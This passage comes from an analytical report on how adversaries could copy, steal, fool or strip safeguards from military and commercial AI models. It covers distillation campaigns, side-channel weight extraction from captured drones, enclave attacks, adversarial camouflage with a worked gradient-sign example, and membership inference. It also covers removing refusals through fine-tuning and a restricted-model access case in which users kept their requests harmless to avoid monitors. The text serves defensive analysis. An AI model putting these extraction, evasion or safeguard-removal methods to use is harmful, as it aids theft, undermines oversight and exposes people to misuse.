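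An intruder on a classified network would also find it hard to copy a model at Alibaba's pace. If 5,000 analysts each sent a language model 50 requests a day, their combined 250,000 requests would be about a twelfth of Alibaba's peak daily traffic. A campaign the size of the July one against OpenAI would be more feasible, because its 16,000 requests over two days would be only about 3% of the analysts' traffic. On GenAI.mil, which has 1.7 million users, they would be under 0.5% even if each user sent one request a day. The intruder would still need thousands of stolen logins to keep the traffic from each account as low as it was in that campaign.

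The agencies' advice to alter the answers is poorly suited to a military network. A commercial customer who is wrongly suspected may get worse code, but a wrongly suspected intelligence analyst could unknowingly pass a subtly degraded assessment to a commander. Blocking the account and calling the analyst would be safer, and an organisation that knows all its users can do that.

The campaigns described here aimed at skills such as coding, and a distilled model may acquire those skills without acquiring the original's mistakes. Evidence that Chinese laboratories gained useful abilities from Claude is therefore weak evidence that anyone could use a distilled model to predict how a military version of Claude would fail. Military systems built on commercial models are still exposed, because an adversary can use the public versions to design attacks without distilling anything.

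Some military users have lost secrets through this copying. One user, whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the People's Liberation Army, uploaded camera footage of a person under surveillance, expecting Kimi to analyse it, but Moonshot passed the request to Claude. DeepSeek also passed Claude requests from an IT operator who was handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. Those requests contained working login details for a government database. A defence ministry that sends its data to a model on someone else's servers has to trust the supplier to run the model it advertises.

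No one in these campaigns tried to copy an image recogniser like the reconnaissance drone's. According to Anthropic's report, however, hackers whose methods point to Russian state espionage broke into drone suppliers and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They spent several days reverse-engineering it and learned its design, its list of hardware parts, which suppliers it depended on and details of an unannounced product.

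## Whether a model can be read from captured hardware

An owner that hosts a model on its own servers can count queries and close suspicious accounts, but it can do neither once a drone carrying the model comes down behind enemy lines. The enemy can then query the model unobserved for months. It can also examine the hardware, for instance by reading the storage chip or measuring the processor's power draw, which could give it the original weights instead of an imitation built from queries. But it has to work with whatever survived the crash, and if it ruins the chip it must wait for another drone.

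### From the storage chip to the processor

While the drone is off, the model's weights are in permanent storage. If the owner has not encrypted them, the enemy can copy the file as easily as photographs from a camera's memory card. The Molniya module from the Zaporizhzhia attack had no encryption. Tom's Hardware reports that modules from intact test drones had none either, so the omission was probably not a one-off. Nvidia responded that these modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, and that it does not design them for military use.

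If the owner has encrypted the weights, the enemy needs the key. But a processor cannot do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and techniques for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for live video on a small computer. The drone therefore has to decrypt the weights before using them. This means the key must be on board when the model starts, and readable weights pass through the processor while the model runs.

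A running chip also gives off physical traces. It draws slightly more power when more of its bits change, and its faint radio emissions vary with the power. A trace that reveals something about a calculation is called a side channel, and researchers have used side channels to recover cipher keys since the 1990s.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by an input that the attacker knows, and the power it draws depends on how many 1s the result has in binary. The attacker has narrowed the weight down to 3 or 5. An input of 1 gives 3 (binary 11) or 5 (binary 101), which both contain two 1s, so measuring the power does not help. An input of 3 gives 9 (1001) or 15 (1111), which contain two and four 1s, so the power differs. Real measurements are noisy, and a 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, so an attacker has to compare the power predicted for candidate values with many measurements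 and choose the value that fits best.

### What side-channel studies have recovered

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano, from the same product family as the modules in the Russian drones. They recovered weights from a network with two convolutional layers while it ran on the chip's Tensor Cores, the units that speed up AI calculations. Earlier attacks had reached only the chip's general-purpose units. The researchers worked under laboratory conditions: they set the chip's clock speed, knew the inputs, and held a probe close to the bare silicon.

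They also measured a desktop graphics card running a language model and picked up informative emissions from a metre away through glass. These measurements were exploratory and fell far short of stealing a language model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns a different risk, the extraction of users' prompts and the replies from language models on small devices.

Horvath and two of the same colleagues also worked on a more sceptical study, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026). It reports that side-channel attacks can reveal the types and arrangement of a network's layers, but that results on weights are much more limited. The researchers knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

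To find out why, they simulated an attacker far stronger than any real one, who could read the side channel without noise. They counted the measurements this attacker needed to build a copy as accurate as the original, even if some of the copy's weights were wrong.

| Target | Layers to recover | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image recogniser | 8 | 5,000 |
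| VGG-11, an older image recogniser | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, another older recogniser | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number grew exponentially with depth. An image recogniser discards detail as it works, so its later layers receive less varied inputs, many of them zero. An attacker who sees only an input of 1 cannot tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 5, and similar ambiguities arise constantly in the deep layers.

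Rounding also makes the weights harder to recover. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit numbers that these networks use are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total is 8, adding either 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker cannot tell which the chip added. Recovering the exact weights of even a simple network could take more than 150,000 noise-free measurements.

Noise makes the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulated noise to BarraCUDA, an earlier physical attack on an edge device. BarraCUDA's target had random weights, and its attacker received the correct values of all earlier weights before working out each weight. Under those conditions, the simulated attack used 12.24 million measurements to recover 86% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 76% of the 288 in the second. When the network was trained and the attacker did not receive the correct earlier weights,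 the same number of measurements yielded 34% of the first layer and about five weights, under 2%, of the second.

A captured module running at 30 frames a second would process 12.24 million images in less than five days. An enemy with months to spare could therefore collect many more measurements, but the number needed grows exponentially with the model's depth, which would soon use up the extra time.

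Qaiss and colleagues also found that an attacker who has recovered only the first few layers can keep them and train the rest on its own images. Compared with training from scratch, this takes fewer images, and misleading images designed on the copy work more often on the original. They studied only 16-bit weights with fractional parts, and leave open whether whole-number weights are easier to recover. The network in *Kraken* had 8-bit whole-number weights, which engineers often choose for small devices to save memory and power. A drone's recogniser may therefore be less safe than the poor results on 16-bit networks suggest.

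Sometimes an enemy needs to extract only a small part of the weights. Horvath and colleagues point out that if a contractor adapts a public model by training a small set of added weights, as developers often do with language models, the enemy can download the public model and extract only the additions.

### Protecting the weights on board

A manufacturer can build a unique key into each processor and use it to encrypt the stored weights, so that an enemy who moves the storage chip to another machine can't read them. But a captured drone will still decrypt the weights for whoever switches it on. To prevent this, the ground crew could load the key just before launch, into memory that is erased when it loses power. A hard crash would then destroy the key, but a soft landing with the battery still connected might not. The crew would also need a secure supply of keys near the front.

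Engineers can also make the side channel harder to read by splitting each secret value into random parts, so that the power drawn at any moment depends partly on chance. The extra arithmetic slows the model and drains the battery faster. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about retrofitting side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, Google's small AI chips.

The back of a chip needs protection too. The Jetson Orin Nano's silicon is exposed, and silicon is transparent to infrared light, so Horvath and colleagues could photograph the layout of its graphics processor and decide where to put their probe. The photograph shows where the chip does its arithmetic but not the weights, which are software. AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon itself, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026).

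A tamper sensor wipes the key when it detects someone opening the case. The sensor needs power, and a false alarm during maintenance would disable the drone. Explosives are a cruder alternative. The Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov says in Vzglyad's *Военный эксперт Кнутов* (2026) that the Hornet, an American strike drone that Ukraine uses, has a brittle foam body that shatters on impact and several detonators inside. He thinks the detonators are also meant to keep the drone's data from leaking.

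A device meant to destroy a drone's computer when the drone is lost has to work almost every time. If it works in 99% of losses and an army loses 1,000 drones, about ten computers will survive intact, and the enemy may need only one. Several of the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia failed to explode.

The surest protection is to keep the valuable model at headquarters and have the drone send its video there, but jamming can cut the link. Deschide.md's *Cipuri americane NVIDIA, descoperite în rachetele și dronele rusești* explains that Russian engineers chose the Jetson Orin because it runs AI on the weapon itself, without a permanent connection to a server. An army can compromise by giving each drone a small model that recognises only the targets of its mission. The enemy would then learn from a captured drone which targets it was sent to find, but nothing about the others.

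### Attacks on secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor meant to hide code and data even from the machine's owner. Intel and AMD offer enclaves on their server processors that encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends this protection to its AI chips, so that the weights stay protected in memory and on the connections between chips. In a process called attestation, the server also produces a signed report of what it is running, which the model's owner can check before sending the weights.

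In 2025 researchers broke several of these enclaves with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, work because the same data in the same place in memory always encrypts to the same value. The attacker cannot decrypt the memory directly, but where only a few values are likely, they can build a dictionary that matches each encrypted value to the original.

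WireTap and a third attack, Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the current type, DDR5, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that it extracted private signing keys even with AMD's extra protection switched on. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could also undermine Nvidia's attestation, because it relies on the enclave in the server's main processor. There was no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

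Two attacks followed in 2026. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor uses this secret to derive the key that signs its reports. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents an interposer that discards chosen updates to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because it can check that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. A month earlier, the benchmarking paper had listed the replay of old data among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects.

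SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board used in the attack costs under $200. The attacker needs control of the server's software and a short time alone with the machine. On Intel's enclaves, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation reports, while the effect on AMD's was more limited. A simple software patch cannot fix the weakness.

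Both chip makers replied that such attacks are outside what their enclaves are meant to withstand. In AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company said it had no plans to mitigate TEE.fail. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope, and both companies took the same position on DDRop. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for a bank renting computers in a guarded data centre, but an enemy that captures an army's command vehicle gains the kind of access that the manufacturers exclude.

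None of these demonstrations was an attempt to steal a model. The forged reports may be the biggest worry for the owner of a large language model, because an owner that sends weights to any server with a valid report could be tricked into sending them to an unprotected one. A commander who expects to lose a vehicle should assume that its enclave will only delay a well-equipped laboratory.

### How the Pentagon decides what to protect

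The main American rules on captured equipment date from 2015. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive amended in December 2020, sets the policy for protecting "critical program information" and makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for carrying it out across the department. The department's companion instruction, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), governs how programmes identify that information, which is essentially anything in a system that gives US forces a technical advantage they would lose if an enemy obtained it. In a reconnaissance drone, the recogniser might qualify, but the airframe and camera might not if anyone can buy similar ones.

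Each programme makes its own list. According to DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, guidance from the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, the programme manager first approves the list. The programme then writes it into its protection plan, which has the anti-tamper plan as an appendix, and sends it to the senior official who decides whether the programme may enter its next phase. Staff then assess the risk to each item to choose protective measures.

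The rules also require programmes to treat the same technology consistently. This matters for AI because several kinds of drone may carry the same recogniser, and an enemy would try to get it from the least protected drone.

The timetable for anti-tamper planning fits AI less well. The Department of Defense's *Program Protection Plan Evaluation Criteria*, an older document, calls for a final anti-tamper plan before the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design. But a contractor can add a new recognition model to a drone by software update years later, when it may be too late to fit a tamper sensor or a processor with a built-in key. A programme that expects to add AI therefore has to choose suitable hardware before it has a model to protect.

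AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, defines anti-tamper work as engineering to "deter and/or delay" the exploitation of critical technologies, so the policy has a more modest aim than preventing exploitation entirely. The definition includes technologies in equipment that the United States sells abroad or develops with other countries.

### The RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had brought the drone down with little damage, but American officials said its operators had lost control of it. Three years later Iran claimed to have flown its own copy (AIN, *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone*, 2014).

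Sources still disagree about how much of the RQ-170 Iran copied. Janes, a defence publisher, lists a copy called the Simorgh and simplified versions called the Saegheh, but found it unclear how the simplified versions carried weapons. Industry sources quoted in USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake* dismissed Iran's copies as cheap mock-ups. In 2026 American forces destroyed a Simorgh during strikes on Iran, according to UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone*, which relied on military footage and analysis by defence publications. Iran had therefore probably built an aircraft of that shape, but the strike is little evidence of how well it flew or avoided radar.

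The dispute concerns the airframe and the equipment inside it. Measuring a wing and testing its materials reveals nothing about a model's weights. An aircraft lost in 2011 is also very unlikely to have carried a modern neural-network recogniser, since these became practical only in the following years. The case shows that an enemy may spend years studying a single captured machine, which is longer than most owners would keep an AI model in service unchanged.

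### AI-equipped drones recovered in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many better comparisons, but no public case in which an enemy demonstrably recovered a model's weights from a captured weapon. Most published examinations list components. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a new version of the Shahed attack drone and found an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin module (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). The agency inferred that the drone could recognise preset targets. It was more cautious about a Russian cruise missile with the same module, which it said "may indicate" AI (*DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*).

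Accounts of the hardware can conflict. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that intercepted V2U drones lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, while Deschide.md describes a two-way link over mobile phone networks. Russia may have built batches with different parts. Groups of V2Us also appeared to coordinate using markings painted on them, which is further evidence of AI.

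Russian specialists have examined Western drones in the same way. *Роботы выходят на войну*, haqqin.az's summary of a New York Times article, describes a Russian intelligence report on a damaged Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone launched by Ukrainian forces. The report praised the quality of the drone's chips and circuit board and noted flaws typical of a prototype. The published details do not mention an AI model.

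The unencrypted Molniya comes closest to a confirmed recovery, but no public account reports that the Ukrainian investigators copied its weights. If they did, they had good reason not to disclose it, because Russia could respond by encrypting its modules.

The boldest claim is about Ukraine's Hornet drone. In May 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had taken one apart but had not obtained the proprietary software that makes it effective. On 6 December Dmitry Kuzyakin, the head of a Russian drone design centre, said his engineers had now opened the drone's "brain". Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* reports that they made it fly in simulation, searching for and destroying targets, until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said they had gained access to protocols and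 data libraries used by the Ukrainian army.

Kuzyakin published no evidence and did not say that the team had extracted weights. According to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he had dismissed the idea of "smart AI" in the Hornet in October, saying that it used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. Both statements could be true, since a recogniser trained before the flight is in a sense preset, but they leave unclear what his team found.

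Knutov expects the hack to reveal the Hornet's radio frequencies, which would help Russia jam it, and to let Russian engineers adapt its machine vision. He is not a careful source on the technology, though. He compares the Hornet to NASA's Curiosity rover and its helicopter, but the rover that carried a helicopter was Perseverance.

If the simulation worked as Kuzyakin described, his team did not need the weights to rehearse ways of hiding Russian lorries from the Hornet.

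## What an adversary gains from a copy

Kuzyakin's engineers may now be able to rehearse against the Hornet, but they have not gained a fleet of Hornets. The value of a copy depends on how its holder wants to use it. An adversary might use the model's abilities, look for inputs that fool the original, recover secrets from its training data, or remove its safeguards.

### Using the capability

A stolen recognition model may be of little use for finding enemy targets. Ukraine needs models that find Russian vehicles, so a Russian drone carrying a stolen Ukrainian model would look for its own side's vehicles. The copy would help more where both armies drive the same Soviet-designed tanks, though it could not distinguish one side's tanks from the other's. It would probably also work less well if the drone used a different camera or flew at a different height. The hardware needed to run the copy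 is cheap enough not to be an obstacle.

Even a model that suits the thief needs an army that can act on its output. A drone may spot a tank within a second, but if the coordinates take 40 minutes to reach an artillery battery, a tank moving at 20 km/h will be 13 kilometres away. Faster data links would remove part of that delay. The rest depends on doctrine, the army's established way of operating, which determines who may order a strike and how many people must confirm the target first. A copy of Project Maven would need even more support, because the thief would have to replace its many sources of data.

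Staff can use a stolen language model at once if they have the chips to run it. A state with good models of its own would mostly gain time, perhaps some months. An imitation would usually be weaker than a stolen original, although OpenAI's study of transferred cyber skills suggests that further training can make up for some of what the copier can't see.

AI models built for hacking depend least on the rest of an army. To use a stolen one, a thief needs computers, an internet connection and a target with unpatched software, and many criminals already have all three.

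### Following the gradient

The gradient lists how much slightly brightening each point in a picture would raise or lower the score for "tank", and anyone with the recogniser's weights can calculate it. It gives the direction of change that alters the score fastest, and a white-box attack changes the picture in that direction. A simple version moves every point by the same small amount, ε:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓc)

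Here x is the original picture, x* is the altered one, c measures the model's error, and ∇ₓc is the gradient of that error. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by ε, whichever makes the error larger.

Suppose a toy recogniser looks at three points, with brightness between 0 and 1, and reports a tank whenever this total is above zero:

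z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

A picture with brightness (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) gives z = 0.7, so the recogniser reports a tank. The attacker darkens x₁ and x₃ by 0.15 and brightens x₂ by 0.15. This lowers z to 0.7 − 0.15 × (2 + 3 + 1) = −0.2, so the recogniser misses the tank.

Because real pictures have many more points, far smaller changes to each one are enough. If each of 100,000 points has a weight of 0.001, shifting every point by 0.01 in the right direction changes the total by 1. Random shifts of the same size typically change it by only about 0.003, because most cancel out.

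A neural network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so attackers usually alter the picture in many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. To design a printed pattern, they also average over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. An owner that follows Kerckhoffs's principle would run the same attacks on its own recogniser before the enemy does.

### Attacking the original through a copy

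In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks the weights uses the gradient of a copy to alter a picture, which may also fool the original. The copy does not have to be exact. Suppose the copy of the toy recogniser is z = 1.5x₁ − 2x₂ + 1.2x₃. All three weights are wrong, but their signs are right, so the attacker makes the same changes as before and the original misses the tank. If the copy also had the wrong sign for x₂, the attacker would darken all three points, and the original's total would stay at 0.7.

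Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the first practical demonstration against a neural network on someone else's servers. They had an online service, MetaMind, train a model to read handwritten digits. The service returned only labels. The researchers then took these steps:

1. They wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and asked the service to label them.
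2. They trained a copy on the answers.
3. They altered each digit in the direction that most changed the copy's answer, which doubled the collection.
4. They had the new digits labelled, retrained the copy and repeated the process until they had 6,400 images.

The finished copy read only 67% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original. Yet the researchers used it to alter digits, and 79% of these fooled the original. A copy that started from 150 standard test digits raised this to 84%. With simpler copies, the researchers fooled models hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and those hosted by Google 89%.

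The researchers also copied a traffic-sign recogniser, and 64–69% of their altered signs fooled the original. The least accurate of their three copies worked about as well for this purpose as the others, so a copy too poor to use as a recogniser can still be good enough to plan an attack. But the conditions were easy, because the researchers altered image files directly, by up to 30% of the full brightness range in the digit tests, and did not have to print anything.

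### White-box, transfer and query-only attacks compared

According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), attacks that use the target's own gradient tend to be the most effective, and transfer attacks are not guaranteed to succeed. An attacker who can query the original can also adjust a pattern by trial and error until the original misses the object.

*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares query-only and white-box attacks on three detectors that find aircraft in overhead images. Two are YOLO models, which process an image in a single pass. The third, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions and then classifies them. ColorFD puts four plain coloured squares on each aircraft and adjusts their positions and colours using the detector's scores. The table gives the share of aircraft that each detector missed.

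| Attack | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Random noise | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| Older query-only method | 43% | 43% | 50% |
| ColorFD, squares anywhere on the aircraft | 72% | 71% | 95% |
| ColorFD, squares guided to sensitive areas | 79% | 80% | 88% |
| White-box method AP-PA | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| White-box method BADEI | 77% | 78% | 95% |

The best query-only attacks did about as well as the white-box ones. An enemy able to test a captured drone might therefore do almost as well without the weights, if it could read the recogniser's scores. But ColorFD tuned its squares to each picture, and an army painting a vehicle does not know what picture the drone will take.

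*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared white-box with transfer attacks, using patterned clothing designed to hide people from raised surveillance cameras. Clothing tuned on YOLO-v2 hid its wearer from that detector 90% of the time, compared with 13–17% for plain or random patterns. Transfer between YOLO models worked up to 87% of the time, but transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN worked only 4–30% of the time. The size of that drop is uncertain, because another comparison in the paper gives 77–79% for transfer from YOLO-v2 to Faster R-CNN. Newer models were also harder to fool. YOLO-v12n, from 2025, still detected 92% of people wearing clothing tuned on YOLO-v2, from 2017.

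Less conspicuous patterns can transfer too. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that camouflage-like patterns reduced the accuracy of various YOLO models by about 37% on average, compared with ordinary patterns of the same kind. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), vehicle camouflage cut accuracy by at least 47% on detectors that its designers had not used.

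Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), from the Belgian and Dutch military academies and other institutions, report higher rates in *Vision Transformers*. Their patches made four image classifiers overlook people in 40% to almost 100% of pictures. They present this as evidence that attacks carry over between architectures, but they appear to have tuned a patch on each target. They also scaled the patches to 30–60% of the picture's size and give no results for random patches, so the classifiers may have missed some people because the patches covered them.

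Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, because transfer attacks had no standard benchmark before *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) proposed one. Many of these rates probably also overstate how well the attacks would work against military models. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) found that in most published tests, the attacker's model and the target were trained on overlapping data, but an enemy rarely has the owner's training images. Extraction partly makes up for this because the copy is trained on the original's answers, which is a good reason to prefer it to a stand-in trained on the enemy's pictures.

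### Painted vehicles seen from above

To fool a drone in flight, a pattern has to work when printed and seen from a distance at changing angles. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre decal for the top of a vehicle, using only colours their printer could reproduce. They tested it in simulation on four detectors, including one whose weights they had used in the design. It never beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

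Results varied much more among models that label every pixel of a picture. The researchers' decal beat the ordinary one by 13 points on the model they had designed it against, and by 60 points on another model they had not used in designing it. Which model is attacked can evidently matter more than whether the attacker has its weights.

The researchers also tested how much it helps to know the exact picture. When each decal was tuned to one picture, the decals succeeded on all 24 pictures in the test, while a single decal for every vehicle and angle succeeded on 42% of them. Success against the model used in the design also fell with height, from 69% at 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres, with the camera looking almost straight down.

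In the physical trial, Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. At distances equivalent to the simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle in all 21 trials. That is too few trials to rule out a success rate of up to 13%, because an attack that works 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05). The decal succeeded once, at closer range.

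Other physical trials went better for the attacker. Huang and colleagues report 75% success with printed clothing, but their cameras were only 3–5 metres up and the pattern covered most of the wearer's body. Guo and colleagues used paper squares to hide four model aircraft in front of a fixed camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reproduces results from an earlier trial that filmed real cars from about 40 metres up. Printed roof patches cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level, which does not always hide the car. At 34%, a car that normally scores 0.9 would still score 0.31, so a detector that reports anything above 0.3 would detect it.

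### What works without a copy

Woo and Lee also tested a random patch on their detector, which finds cars from above. In edited images, the random patch cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 20%, and their designed roof patch cut it to 6%. The random patch therefore caused a drop 72% as large as the designed patch did, although Woo and Lee credit the damage mainly to the design. An enemy could print a random patch without knowing anything about the model.

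Ordinary camouflage and decoys can also fool people. An analyst who sees a bright printed square on a lorry may look more closely, whereas a net hides the lorry from both the analyst and the recogniser. A copy is still useful, even without the gradient, because an enemy can photograph its vehicles under several kinds of net and test the photographs on the copy to find which net the recogniser handles worst.

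A second sensor or a human check would limit the damage when a recogniser is fooled, but The Forge warns that a human check reduces the speed that makes AI attractive.

The case for protecting an intrusion detector from copying is stronger. Its input is digital traffic, which an attacker can alter without having to account for ink, weather or altitude. The changes still have to leave the malware working, which rules out many changes based on the copy's gradient, but the attacker needs only one variant that gets past the original detector.

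### Secrets in the training data

Models usually fit the records they were trained on slightly better than similar records that were not in the training data. Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a particular record was in the training data. With a language model, the adversary calculates the probability the model assigns to each word of a document and compares the results with those for similar documents.

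A stolen model could expose a source. For example, a foreign ministry that suspects a leak might give six officials slightly different versions of a memo, then later steal a language model that an intelligence agency trained on its own files. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the fourth version than to the other five, the ministry has a good idea who leaked the memo, even if the model would never output it.

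The test works less well on a large pile of documents. Suppose the ministry checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, and the test flags 60% of those 100 and 5% of the rest. It flags 60 documents correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 11% of the flagged documents were in the training data.

Reconstruction attacks recover records that the adversary does not already have. According to Wang and Luan, earlier research showed that these attacks can build on membership inference. The adversary has a language model write many passages and keeps those the model has probably memorised. With an image recogniser, the adversary can start from a grey picture and adjust it along the gradient until the score for "missile launcher" is high. The result is usually closer to a blurred average than to a photograph, but it could still reveal what the owner has seen and wants to find. For example,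 if the recogniser has learned the shape of a launcher that has left its hangar only once, for a night test, the adversary can infer that somebody photographed the test.

A stolen model should reveal more than an imitation trained only on answers collected from the original, but either can reveal only secrets that the original contains. A commercial model on a classified network contains none of the army's secrets if analysts only attach documents to their questions, because that does not change the weights. Training such models further on data from the theatre of operations, as Elbaum advises, would put secrets into them.

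### Removing the safeguards

Developers safeguard a language model by training it to refuse some requests, which changes its weights, and they may also run separate software that screens questions and answers. A thief who steals only the weights does not get the screening software and has no reason to replace it.

Removing trained refusals takes a little more work. Wang and Luan describe harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further on malicious examples. To remove refusals, the thief would use examples of dangerous requests with answers. Anyone who builds an imitation can leave the refusals out, perhaps without trying. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* reports that copying a medical model's behaviour undermined its safety training.

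Zhao and colleagues link cheap copying to chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Criminals can also start from models with public weights, so a copy gives them something new only if it is more capable than those. A restricted hacking model is therefore the most dangerous one to lose. A state with its own AI laboratories can train a model without safeguards, so it gains less from removing them and would want the copy mainly for its capabilities.

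The reconnaissance drone's recogniser has no refusals for an enemy to remove. A weapon might have separate rules, such as a list of places it must not strike, but an enemy that puts the recogniser in its own weapon can leave those rules out.

In the table below, the experiments support the ratings for fooling an image recogniser. The other ratings are judgements based on how the models work and what an adversary would need.

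| Deployment | Using the capability | Fooling the original | Learning about training data | Removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser in a drone | Low, unless both sides field similar vehicles | Moderate at close range, doubtful from high up; a captured drone may serve as well as a copy | Low to moderate; may show which equipment the owner has seen | Very low |
| Language model on a closed network | Moderate; perhaps some months' lead for a state with good models | Moderate; the adversary can practise misleading it, but a public version may be enough | High if the agency trained it on classified files, otherwise low | Moderate for criminals, low for a state that can train its own |
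| Restricted hacking model | High; needs little besides computers and targets | Low; the thief wants to use it, not evade it | Low, unless its training included secret software flaws | High, especially for criminals |

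## How well access controls hold against determined attackers

To stop an adversary from copying or stealing a model, its owner can check who queries it, limit what it returns, watch for suspicious queries and guard the weights.

### Checking who may query

More than 15,000 linked accounts got past OpenAI's sign-up checks before the company shut down the July 2026 campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI then tightened those checks, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that the AI companies treat such copying as a breach of their terms of service, but a company can do little to enforce a contract against a customer who signed up abroad under a false name. Standards for access to frontier models are also fragmented because the laboratories set them ad hoc, according to *Gatekeeping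 the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

For a defence ministry, which can vet each user, a closer comparison is Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic opened to about 50 selected organisations in April 2026. Outsiders were using it on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes them as members of a private channel on the chat service Discord. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had a login. The group worked out the model's online location from Anthropic's naming of earlier models, which it had learned from data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers had entered Mercor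 through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no sign that its own systems were breached (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The more specific details come from Bloomberg's source. The group could reportedly use Mythos and some other unreleased models, but none of these accounts suggests that it obtained any weights.

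Soon afterwards the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* gives security and a shortage of computing power as reasons. But having fewer customers would not have kept the Discord group out, because its login came from a supplier. Anthropic would have needed to limit which contractors could use the model and from which machines. The model's location was also a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, since people who knew the old names could guess the new one.

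The group asked Mythos only for harmless things, such as simple websites, so a monitor that looked for hacking requests would have found none. Tom's Hardware explains this as a way to avoid notice.

A closed network would have blocked this route, because a contractor's login would not work from a home computer. It would not stop the contractor from misusing the login at work or letting a colleague use it.

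### Limiting what the model returns

If some impostors will get in anyway, the owner can limit how much each user can copy. A cap of 100 queries a day would slow a single account, but an attacker with 400 accounts could still send 40,000 a day.

The owner can also make each answer less informative. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, copying a simple model took about fifty times as many queries when its scores were hidden. Zhao and colleagues note that all such measures involve a trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful. For example, an analyst with 500 intelligence leads needs the scores to decide which to read first. The ministry could round the scores, or show them only to the analysts who use them, which would require running two versions of the interface.

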